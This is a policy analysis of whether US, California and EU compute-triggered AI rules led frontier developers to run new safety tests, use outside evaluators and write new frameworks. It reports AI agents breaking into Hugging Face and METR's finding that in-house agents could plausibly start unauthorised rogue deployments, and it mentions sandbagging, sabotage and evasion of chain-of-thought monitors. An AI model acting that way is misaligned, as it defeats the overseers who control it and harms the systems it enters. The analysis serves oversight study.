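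No public document shows which companies answered the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) AI survey, which models they described, what their test results were or whether any official acted on an answer. BIS normally keeps survey responses confidential and publishes only aggregated data. In its paperwork for an earlier survey, it told companies that even their participation was exempt from freedom-of-information requests. BIS usually finishes a report within 12 to 18 months, but its 2025 filing gives no findings from the AI survey.

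In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and wrote that the compute threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Most respondents to the survey can therefore have had few finished models above 10^26 operations to report. The red-team results that the White House mentioned must have come from very few models, from models still in development, or from smaller models that companies chose to describe anyway.

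### The quarterly rule that never took effect

The order called for ongoing reports, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to collect them. Every quarter, a company would have to email BIS if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months. The same would apply to large computing clusters. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

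BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. That is about eight weeks of one person's time, a trivial expense compared with the cost of training a frontier model. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, still asked to reduce the burden by reporting every six or twelve months, having 60 days to answer follow-up questions, and simply confirming when nothing had changed. These requests concerned paperwork, which is consistent with a rule that would have required more reports but not more tests.

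The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, a little over three months before the revocation, and there is no sign that Commerce issued a final rule. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but did not by itself remove the legal power to do so. BIS still relied on section 705 for other mandatory surveys later in 2025, so the new administration could have kept asking AI developers the same questions.

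The lower threshold for biological models may never have had any practical use. BIS left those models out of the proposed rule and planned to cover them in a separate survey, but its 2025 list includes no such survey.

### Did reporting cause any new tests?

The order probably changed few of the developers' safety practices, if any. It required a company to report only the red-team testing that it "has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

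The order did contain one mechanism that might have raised standards. Once the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within Commerce, had written guidance on red-teaming, companies were to report how their models performed in tests based on it. This could have pushed developers towards a common method, even without an explicit duty to test. But the frameworks NIST published were voluntary, and BIS left NIST's guidance out of the questions listed in its proposed rule. BIS could still have asked about it, because the listed questions were only a minimum.

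A mandatory question can still change behaviour. A company might test its model for biological-weapons risks because it doesn't want to tell the government that it never checked. It might equally avoid testing because it would have to report a worrying result. There is no public record of a developer attributing a test to the survey.

The limited evidence suggests the effect was small. The companies most likely to have received the survey had already promised, in the White House commitments, to test for most of the same dangers. Almost a year after the survey, only OpenAI and Anthropic had fully met that promise, by Wang and colleagues' count. If the survey had prompted the other companies to catch up, we might expect some sign of that in their publications. This is weak evidence, because a company could have run a test for Commerce and kept it private.

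Reporting test results to Commerce is therefore best seen as an existing practice that the order formalised, while giving notice of training plans and computing clusters was new. Nobody outside the government can judge whether that notice made anyone safer, because that depends on what officials did with it.

### The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements

The clearest new testing in this period came from another part of Commerce, the US AI Safety Institute, which the department set up within NIST after Biden signed the order. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to test their new models before release, according to Gizmodo's *The Biden Administration Touts Its Big Year in AI*. By the order's first anniversary, the institute had completed pre-deployment testing of one new model, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks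 One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

A government body had tested a private company's unreleased model, which would probably not have happened without federal action. But the agreements were voluntary and had no compute trigger, so they are not evidence that section 4.2 worked. The two companies may have signed partly because they expected compulsory reporting anyway and preferred to deal with friendly technical staff. However, the UK set up a similar institute, which also tests models before release, without any compute-triggered law.

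The agreements remained in place after the order was revoked. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 CAISI signed pre-deployment testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS. This raised the number of participating developers from two to five, although no federal duty required them to report anything.

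CSIS traces much of the government's renewed interest to Anthropic's Mythos model, which Anthropic released only to a restricted group in April 2026 after it reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House briefly considered making pre-release review compulsory, but in June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for early government access and ruled out licensing or preclearance. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days to assess a model, but the final order allowed less, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Two administrations with opposite views on AI regulation both wanted to see frontier models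 early, which suggests that the models' capabilities largely drove the demand.

### What continued after the revocation

As far as the public record shows, compulsory reports to Commerce stopped after the order was revoked, while safety tests, system cards and frameworks continued. No compute-triggered duty bound developers in either the United States or the EU for just over six months, from the revocation until the EU's duties began on 2 August 2025. If the industry's safety testing had depended on the order, it should have declined in that period, but there is no sign of a general decline.

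There are two reasons to be cautious about this inference. A practice can outlast its cause, because a company that hired a red team to satisfy a regulator may keep the team after the regulator is gone. Other pressures, such as the Seoul deadline and the approaching EU duties, also overlapped with the gap. The inference is strongest for the leading developers' tests, which began before the order, and weakest for security measures, which outsiders could not observe at any stage.

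Not every lapse in that period resulted from the revocation. Grok 4's missing system card did not, because the order never required public system cards. At most, xAI would have had to send the Commerce Department a confidential report.

### The case that the order mattered

The reporting duty was a small part of the order, which included more than 100 requirements for federal agencies, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The order's defenders can reasonably argue that it mainly affected the government. The White House counted over 250 AI specialists hired across federal agencies in the first year, though many worked on matters unrelated to frontier safety. The Commerce Department gained an institute with technical staff, a consortium of about 280 members and working relationships with two leading developers. When Mythos alarmed the White House in 2026, the government already had an office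 that knew how to test such a model.

This argument is fairly strong, but it is better evidence that the order as a whole had an effect than that its compute trigger did. The institute could have hired the same people and signed the same agreements without section 4.2.

The trigger's lasting effect was on the thresholds in later state laws. CSIS describes the high compute thresholds in state bills as inspired by the order, so the order helped determine which companies the California, New York and Illinois laws cover. It may also have made those laws easier to pass by giving legislators a figure that the industry already knew. However, none of the three laws copied the order's requirement that developers tell the government about planned training runs. The EU's notification duty comes closest, since a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold,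 even if training has not finished.

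## Did the laws lead to safety tests that would not otherwise have been run?

The 2023 executive order required developers to report the safety tests they had run, but didn't require them to run any. California's SB 53 is much the same. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test their models, so it is more likely than SB 53, the other law in force, to have caused new tests.

The laws probably led to some additional safety tests, mostly at companies that had been testing little. But in the clearest new testing between August 2025 and November 2026, outside evaluators examined how developers use and monitor their own models internally. Neither law requires that kind of testing.

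### What the Code requires developers to test

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns Article 55 into a procedure that a signatory must complete before it releases a model. The signatory starts by identifying risks. It compiles its own list from sources such as incident data and research on similar models, but must always include four:

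- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as using personalised deception to change the beliefs of large populations or senior decision-makers.

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It may release the model only if the risks are acceptable under the criteria set in its own framework. The company therefore chooses the standard it has to meet, as in California, but unlike in California it can't decide to skip the tests.

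The Code sets fairly demanding standards for the tests. They must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration to find behavior nobody thought to test for. Testers must work as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, and give the model the tools it will have in real products. A model that answers hacking questions badly in a chat window might do much better if it can run code for several hours, so a test without those tools could understate the risk. Testers must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and check whether safeguards survive attempts to break them.

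The Code also sets a rough minimum of 20 business days for evaluators to test most risks with most methods. Where appropriate, evaluators should get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering.

CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, judged that these measures go far beyond what the industry was doing. It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. This is compatible with the mapping study described earlier, which found precedents for most of the draft Code at five or more companies, because the leading companies were already running most of these kinds of test while many others weren't. The Code therefore mostly formalised existing tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, but some of the tests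 were plausibly new for Mistral AI and xAI, which had done less before signing the chapter.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the laws led to new tests. Signatories send full results to the AI Office in their confidential Model Reports, and the Code requires them to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could have started testing for all four risks in 2025 without the public seeing any result.

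### When a developer can skip outside evaluators

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test each model, with two exceptions.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. A model already on the market when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

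This exemption mostly helps developers releasing smaller or cheaper versions of existing models. A new flagship model that is clearly more capable than its predecessor should not qualify. The comparison is separate for each risk, so a model that is better at hacking but no better at biology would still need outside cyber tests.

The other exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse because there are few qualified evaluators, and they may all refuse a company that offers poor terms. California Assembly members worried about the same shortage when they added yearly audits to an early version of SB 53, so they delayed the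 audits until 2030 to let the "nascent industry" of AI auditors grow.

A developer that uses either exception must justify this in its Model Report. The AI Office can therefore see how often companies use the exceptions, but the public can't.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days.

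Outside evaluators rarely had these rights before the Code. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 promised that outside evaluators could report their findings without suppression. If a company published criteria for free access to a model without its usual safeguards, that would be strong evidence of the Code's effect, since companies have little other reason to write such criteria.

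### California's duty to describe

SB 53, by contrast, requires a large developer only to describe its use of outside evaluators, in its framework and in its report on each new model. California Assembly staff wrote that the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

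*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the kind of transparency SB 53 requires isn't enough. But it acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments, so SB 53 formalises whatever testing a company had already promised in its framework.

Disclosure could also lead to new tests indirectly, because a developer may not want to publish a report saying that nobody outside the company examined its model. This pressure is probably stronger in California than it was under the executive order, because customers and journalists can read the California reports, while the Commerce Department kept the order's reports confidential.

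The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing the law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), takes a more favourable view. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own practices and government bodies checking their claims. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. This seems right, since SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to test a model, and without capable outside evaluators the state would mostly rely on the companies' own accounts.

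### Did developers add the Code's risks to their frameworks?

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), no company's framework comprehensively covered all four of the Code's compulsory risks in July 2025. Anthropic's had no comprehensive approach to cyberattacks and didn't address manipulation. Meta's omitted loss of control. The article's author gave feedback on the Code during drafting and clearly supports it, but these omissions are easy to check against the frameworks.

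Manipulation is the most useful of the four risks for identifying the Code's effect, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code. The timing and the match with the Code suggest it had some influence. However, the company said the change built on research into manipulation that it had already begun. The change is probably best classed as formalised, with the Code affecting when the company added manipulation to the framework more than whether it studied the subject.

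OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction, removing persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025. A few months later it signed a Code that requires signatories to assess manipulation, so it must cover the subject in its reports to the AI Office even if its public framework omits it. A comparison of public frameworks would miss any testing done to meet this requirement, and so understate the Code's effect.

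Loss of control is less useful for this purpose because both laws cover it. The models' growing ability to act without supervision would also have given developers a reason to test for it.

### Outside testing before and after the duties began

Outside testing of frontier models began before any of these laws existed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and was then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023. The laws might still have changed how many companies use outside evaluators, how much time the evaluators get and what they can see.

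The models released around August 2025 provide little evidence of the EU's effect. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's rules on evaluators with the practice of eight companies. Of the five Western models it covers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4 came out before the duties began. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after they began, so it must have planned most of the testing earlier. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, came out long enough afterwards for the duty to have shaped its testing. The comparison shows that outsiders had started to use the Code as a benchmark, even for companies that hadn't signed it, such as Meta.

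METR's publications give a longer record, though for only one evaluator. The table combines METR's dated list of updates with two items from its featured research list. It includes every review or investigation of a named developer that METR published from October 2025 to early November 2026.

| Published | Developer | What METR examined |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | OpenAI | Method of the risk tests for gpt-oss, an open-weight model |
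| 28 October 2025 | Anthropic | Pilot report on sabotage risk, summer 2025 |
| 12 March 2026 | Anthropic | Sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March 2026 | Anthropic | Internal systems for monitoring AI agents |
| 8 May 2026 | Anthropic | Section on automated research in the February risk report |
| 19 May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Risks from AI agents used inside the companies |
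| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, before release |
| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, before release |
| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic | Section on misalignment in the August risk report |
| 22 October 2026 | OpenAI | Internal systems for monitoring AI agents |
| 5 November 2026 | Anthropic | Section on automated research in the August risk report |

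Only two of the twelve items are evaluations of a model before release, which is the kind of outside testing the Code requires. Another reviews OpenAI's method for such tests. The other nine mostly concern what models might do inside the company, or how well the company would detect it. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to have outside evaluators examine their monitoring systems or review their risk reports.

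Eight of the items involve Anthropic and five involve OpenAI, while Google and Meta appear only in the joint assessment of May 2026. If the Code had prompted this work, we might expect more signatories on the list. But this is weak evidence, since other signatories may have used different evaluators or government institutes. METR also published many earlier model evaluations separately, so the table can't show that its pre-release testing increased.

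Testing time is easier to compare. In each of the two exercises on monitoring systems, METR staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined them for the OpenAI exercise. Three weeks is about 15 business days, less than the Code recommends for testing a model, although testing a monitoring system is a different task.

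Evaluators have criticised testing just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. It argues that such testing could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but METR made a similar argument in January 2025.

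The Code only partly addresses this criticism. It requires tests throughout development, but the earlier tests can be light and automated, and the duty to use outside evaluators applies to the full assessment before release. A signatory could probably meet that duty with the late testing that Apollo describes.

### Risks from models used inside the company

Developers use their most capable models internally, often for months before releasing them. A model that writes much of a company's code could in principle sabotage its safety research or set up copies of itself that nobody monitors. AI Frontiers describes the Code's treatment of such models as a crucial gap, because the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Once a developer plans to release a model, it must describe the model's internal uses in the Model Report, but it does not have to write a report for a model it never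 releases.

SB 53 does cover internal use. A large developer must address the risk from such use in its framework and regularly send Cal OES summaries of "any assessment" of that risk. Developers can submit these summaries confidentially, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page on Cal OES's website. On the default quarterly schedule, each large developer would have sent about three summaries by the end of September 2026, but the public can't find out whether any did.

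Sending the summaries is new for every large developer, because no earlier law required it and the recipient didn't previously have this role. It is less clear whether the assessments themselves are new. Because the requirement covers "any" assessments, a developer that has done none has nothing to send. The executive order had the same weakness. SB 53 does more to close the gap, because it requires companies to carry out any such assessments they promise in their frameworks.

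Anthropic was already doing these assessments before the law required them. METR reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53 and two months before the law took effect. The report dates from that summer, so Anthropic must have started the work before the signing. It might have been anticipating the bill, but there is no particular sign of this. The duty formalised the assessments and gave them an additional reader.

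Anthropic's later risk reports, dated February and August 2026, don't follow California's default timetable either. The six-month gap matches the Code's interval for updating the Model Report on a company's most capable models, but a single gap is weak evidence that the Code determined the schedule. Anthropic also publishes these reports and allows METR to criticise them, which goes beyond SB 53.

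The most interesting case is METR's May 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning agents running without the company's authorisation, but could not have made them highly robust. METR thanked the companies for giving it more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

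This test was new, but it was probably not a result of SB 53. The law did not require the companies to let outsiders in, and METR described a process with "no established template", which would be odd if the test had been built around a statutory form. The test did begin within about two months of SB 53 taking effect, and Meta took part even though its framework had omitted loss of control as recently as July 2025. Having to write about internal use for California may have made the companies more willing to participate.

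Its findings might not reach Cal OES, because a developer could reasonably conclude that a small rogue deployment falls well short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But an assessment of the worst plausible outcome should probably count as a catastrophic risk assessment.

### Embedded evaluators after the 2026 incidents

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

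Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR comes closer to this standard because it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it model access and usage credits.

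In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team has six researchers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

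This goes well beyond the Code, which requires access to a model and relevant information about it, but not to the company's staff and daily work. The publication terms are also stronger, but they don't apply to every evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that does narrower reviews, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The Code's 30-day limit on delays protects evaluators with access after release, so it may not help SecureBio when it reviews a model before release.

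OpenAI moved more slowly. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that in October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. SB 53's whistleblower provisions would be of limited help in such a case because they protect disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators.

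On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. He noted that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge, and that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them.

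The embedded evaluators are new, but the July incidents and the political reaction to them are a much better explanation than the compute-triggered duties. Both companies had signed the Code, and the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, six weeks before the pledges, so the companies might have wanted to show the Commission that they took outside evaluation seriously. But a company trying to satisfy the Commission would more naturally have promised what the Code requires, such as free access for qualified researchers after release. The pledges instead address how little outsiders knew about what agents were doing during development, which the July incidents had exposed.

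The law could still affect whether the arrangements last. A promise in a chief executive's essay doesn't have the legal force of a published framework. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote embedded evaluators into its Californian framework, it could face a penalty for ending the arrangement without changing the framework, and it would have to publish its reasons for changing it.

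## Did the laws produce new safety documents, or new names for old ones?

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had two standing safety documents. One was a voluntary policy that dated from 2023. The other was a newer document for regulators, which the company had named as its SB 53 framework, so California could fine the company for violating it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI each kept a single document and revised it. Mistral AI had published no such document.

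Most of what these companies published for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice restated what they already did, often in nearly the same words. Meta added the most text, but it isn't clear how much of it reflects new practice. The additions that clearly resulted from a law are narrow, and more of them came from the Code than from SB 53.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces individual commitments through the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however loosely. A change is material if it alters something such as the scope, trigger or strength of the obligation. A language model helped with the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human who checked it, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

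### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; and sabotage and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

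Anthropic said that much of its new document was "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and that the older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of best practice, even where it differed from the law. Anthropic had a reason to stress continuity, because it had supported SB 53 and wanted Congress to adopt something similar, but the document's text mostly supports its claim.

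Anthropic copied changes from its voluntary policy into its compliance framework. The clearest case is the threshold for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic issued version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July 2026. Sixteen days later it revised that threshold in the compliance framework, citing alignment with version 3.4. A June revision had already adopted terminology from two versions of the policy that Anthropic issued in April. So Anthropic seems to decide on thresholds in the voluntary policy first and then update the legal document to match. If SB 53 were driving these decisions, we might expect changes to appear first in the compliance framework.

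Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to developing plans for auditing its security programme. Anthropic expected these audits to include independent checks of its threat modelling, sampling to see whether its controls worked, and regular tests by outside red-teamers with industry-wide reputations. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this passage, and its contents list has no section on security. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's compliance framework is a statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", with examples such as penetration testing and third-party risk assessments.

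The commitment lost much of its detail in the move. Zhu first coded it as removed, and reclassified it as relocated only after repeated checks, because some form of independent review remained. California can now penalise Anthropic for breaking the commitment, but the new version would be much easier to keep than the old one, so it is hard to say whether the public is better off.

It is also unclear when the passage moved. The compliance framework is two months older than version 3.0 of the policy, so Anthropic might have written the security passage in December and then dropped the original as redundant. It might equally have added the passage later. Zhu had to use the July 2026 text because the three earlier versions were no longer on Anthropic's portal.

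In March 2026 Anthropic revised its tiers for all four risks in the Code and introduced "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation. The manipulation tiers are the best example in the document of new text that came from a law, in this case a European one. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, and Anthropic's older policy hadn't addressed it as of July 2025. The tiers for cyberattacks are a weaker example because both the Code and SB 53 cover that risk, and Anthropic had already been testing for it without a formal threshold. No public evidence shows whether the manipulation tiers led Anthropic to run any new tests.

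Anthropic also published a policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy on 4 December 2025, four weeks before SB 53's whistleblower provisions began. The timing suggests the law had some influence, but Anthropic already had one of the stronger written protections for employees, so the policy seems to formalise existing practice.

**What Anthropic withdrew.** The July 2026 version of the compliance framework has a changelog with four entries, dated from December 2025 to July 2026. Readers can't check Anthropic's summary of each change against the earlier texts. For the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has kept every version available and has published marked-up copies of five revisions.

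There may be an innocent explanation, such as not wanting outdated legal documents in circulation. Anthropic's promise to publish a changelog also goes a little further than SB 53, which requires only a justification. But anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its framework in April 2026 would need version 1.1, which only Anthropic and perhaps a regulator could supply.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

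OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and its current version in April 2025. It published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect. (Microsoft's older framework has the same name.) During those months, OpenAI presumably treated the Preparedness Framework as sufficient to comply with the law. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the older one as still "the foundation" of its approach.

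OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller safety and security framework that the Code requires. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and reserved the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

Many of its definitions come straight from the laws. OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk uses SB 53's figures for deaths and damage. Its definition of loss of control also uses SB 53's list of acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them. The definitions of cyber and CBRN risk follow the Code. They closely match the wording in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that marks whether each passage derives from the Code, SB 53 or neither. For example, both documents refer to "significantly lowering the barriers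 to entry for malicious actors".

The new document takes its most important thresholds from the Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical. For CBRN and cyber risks, it relabels these as the upper two of its three tiers, with only small changes of wording. For instance, a model reaches Tier 2 for CBRN if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

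The tiers for loss of control are newer. The Preparedness Framework already set thresholds for AI self-improvement, but treated matters such as evading safeguards mainly as research topics. The new document has three tiers covering autonomy, deception and unsanctioned action. A model reaches the second if, among other things, it can reliably evade monitoring of its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement, so it has promised rather little about how it will use them.

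OpenAI's public summary has a heading for harmful manipulation but no tiers or test for it, whereas METR's template includes at least one tier beyond current capabilities for every risk. The Code probably explains why OpenAI returned to the subject in a public document thirteen months after dropping persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still at an early stage with manipulation and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. The full version that goes to the AI Office may include more on manipulation.

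Two procedures are harder to explain without the EU's rules:

- OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. The three exceptions it allows itself, such as being about to release a better model within a month, are the Code's.
- The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees systemic risk under the framework for EU purposes.

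Both are real additions to OpenAI's procedures, though neither requires the company to learn anything more about a model before releasing it.

The section on outside experts is vaguer than the Code. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain" their input, including from independent evaluators. As a signatory, OpenAI is still bound by the Code, regardless of its public summary. But California enforces the company's own text, and it would be very difficult to show that OpenAI had violated a statement that it "may" do something.

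### The companies that revised a single document

Zhu's collection contains no second framework from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. The table shows how much of each earlier version the companies kept in revisions from December 2025 onwards. "Changed" includes commitments that the company strengthened, weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Commitments in the earlier version | Kept without material change | Changed | Added |
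|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | 43 | 39 | 4 | 5 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 40 | 27 | 13 | 8 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 49 | 25 | 24 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 39 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 48 | 14 | 34 | 10 |

Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is a moderate revision of a framework that already addressed most of the Code's risks. The change that best matches the laws' requirements is in how Google explained the revision. It had described earlier versions in blog posts, and the only page of updates it had attached to the framework, in March 2025, recorded just a corrected link. In April 2026 it put an itemised list of substantive changes in the document itself. The Code requires a changelog with each update and SB 53 requires a published justification, so the laws probably formalised Google's existing practice of explaining its revisions.

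Microsoft slightly weakened one of its commitments and gave regulation as the reason, which few companies have done for any change. In its 2025 framework, it promised an explicit discussion every six months of how to improve the document. In the 2026 version, it promised one at least every twelve months, and in the changelog it described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Twelve months is the minimum under both SB 53 and the Code, so Microsoft could have kept its stricter schedule without breaking either.

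### Did the laws raise the floor?

A defender of these laws could concede nearly everything so far and still argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were always going to change least, and that the purpose of a common rule is to bring other companies closer to them. Anthropic (2025) made this argument when it endorsed SB 53, writing that the law would create a level playing field on which disclosure was "mandatory, not optional". The relevant cases are therefore Meta and xAI, whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored low, and Mistral, which had no framework.

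Meta is the best evidence for this view. In April 2026 it replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which has at least 95 commitments, up from 49. Of the 81 material changes, 57 were additions, more than in any other revision that Zhu traced. Meta had not issued a new version for 14 months, and this one came about three months after SB 53 took effect. Meta hadn't signed the Code, so it had not promised the Commission a framework in the Code's form. SB 53 is therefore a likelier influence, perhaps along with Article 55 of the AI Act.

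However, the count covers only written commitments. A company as big as Meta surely already had some practice on most of the ten matters that SB 53 requires a framework to cover. If Meta wrote down existing practice to fill in the list, the law mostly formalised what it was already doing. The public would still know more, and California could now hold Meta to what it wrote. Meta may also have made some of the additions because its models were improving, not because of the law.

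The longer document is less strict in at least one respect. Under the old rule, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The new rule lets Meta deploy such a model if it has strong evidence that its mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta disclosed this change in its changelog.

xAI's record is less encouraging. It published a draft Risk Management Framework in February 2025 and a final one in August. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, it published a new version under the title "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is almost exactly the statute's term. It kept 39 of the 43 earlier commitments without material change, strengthened three, weakened one and added five. The name changed much more than the content did. Still, the new title strongly suggests that xAI considers itself a large frontier developer, which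 is useful to know when the state keeps no register.

The second xAI revision, in June 2026, changed far more. The December version had said that xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model makes statements contradicting its own apparent beliefs. This threshold was very lenient, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, but a regulator could have checked it. xAI replaced it with general criteria for whether each systemic risk is acceptable, with a margin of security. These terms come from the Code, and xAI adopted them about a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The new version probably fits the Code's format better and would be harder for California to enforce.

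Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from xAI for any of its revisions. Only the June 2026 revision came after SB 53 began to require a published justification for material modifications. The statute doesn't define "material", so Zhu's count of changed commitments does not by itself establish that xAI broke the law. But 44 material changes with no public explanation are what one would expect if the duty had little effect.

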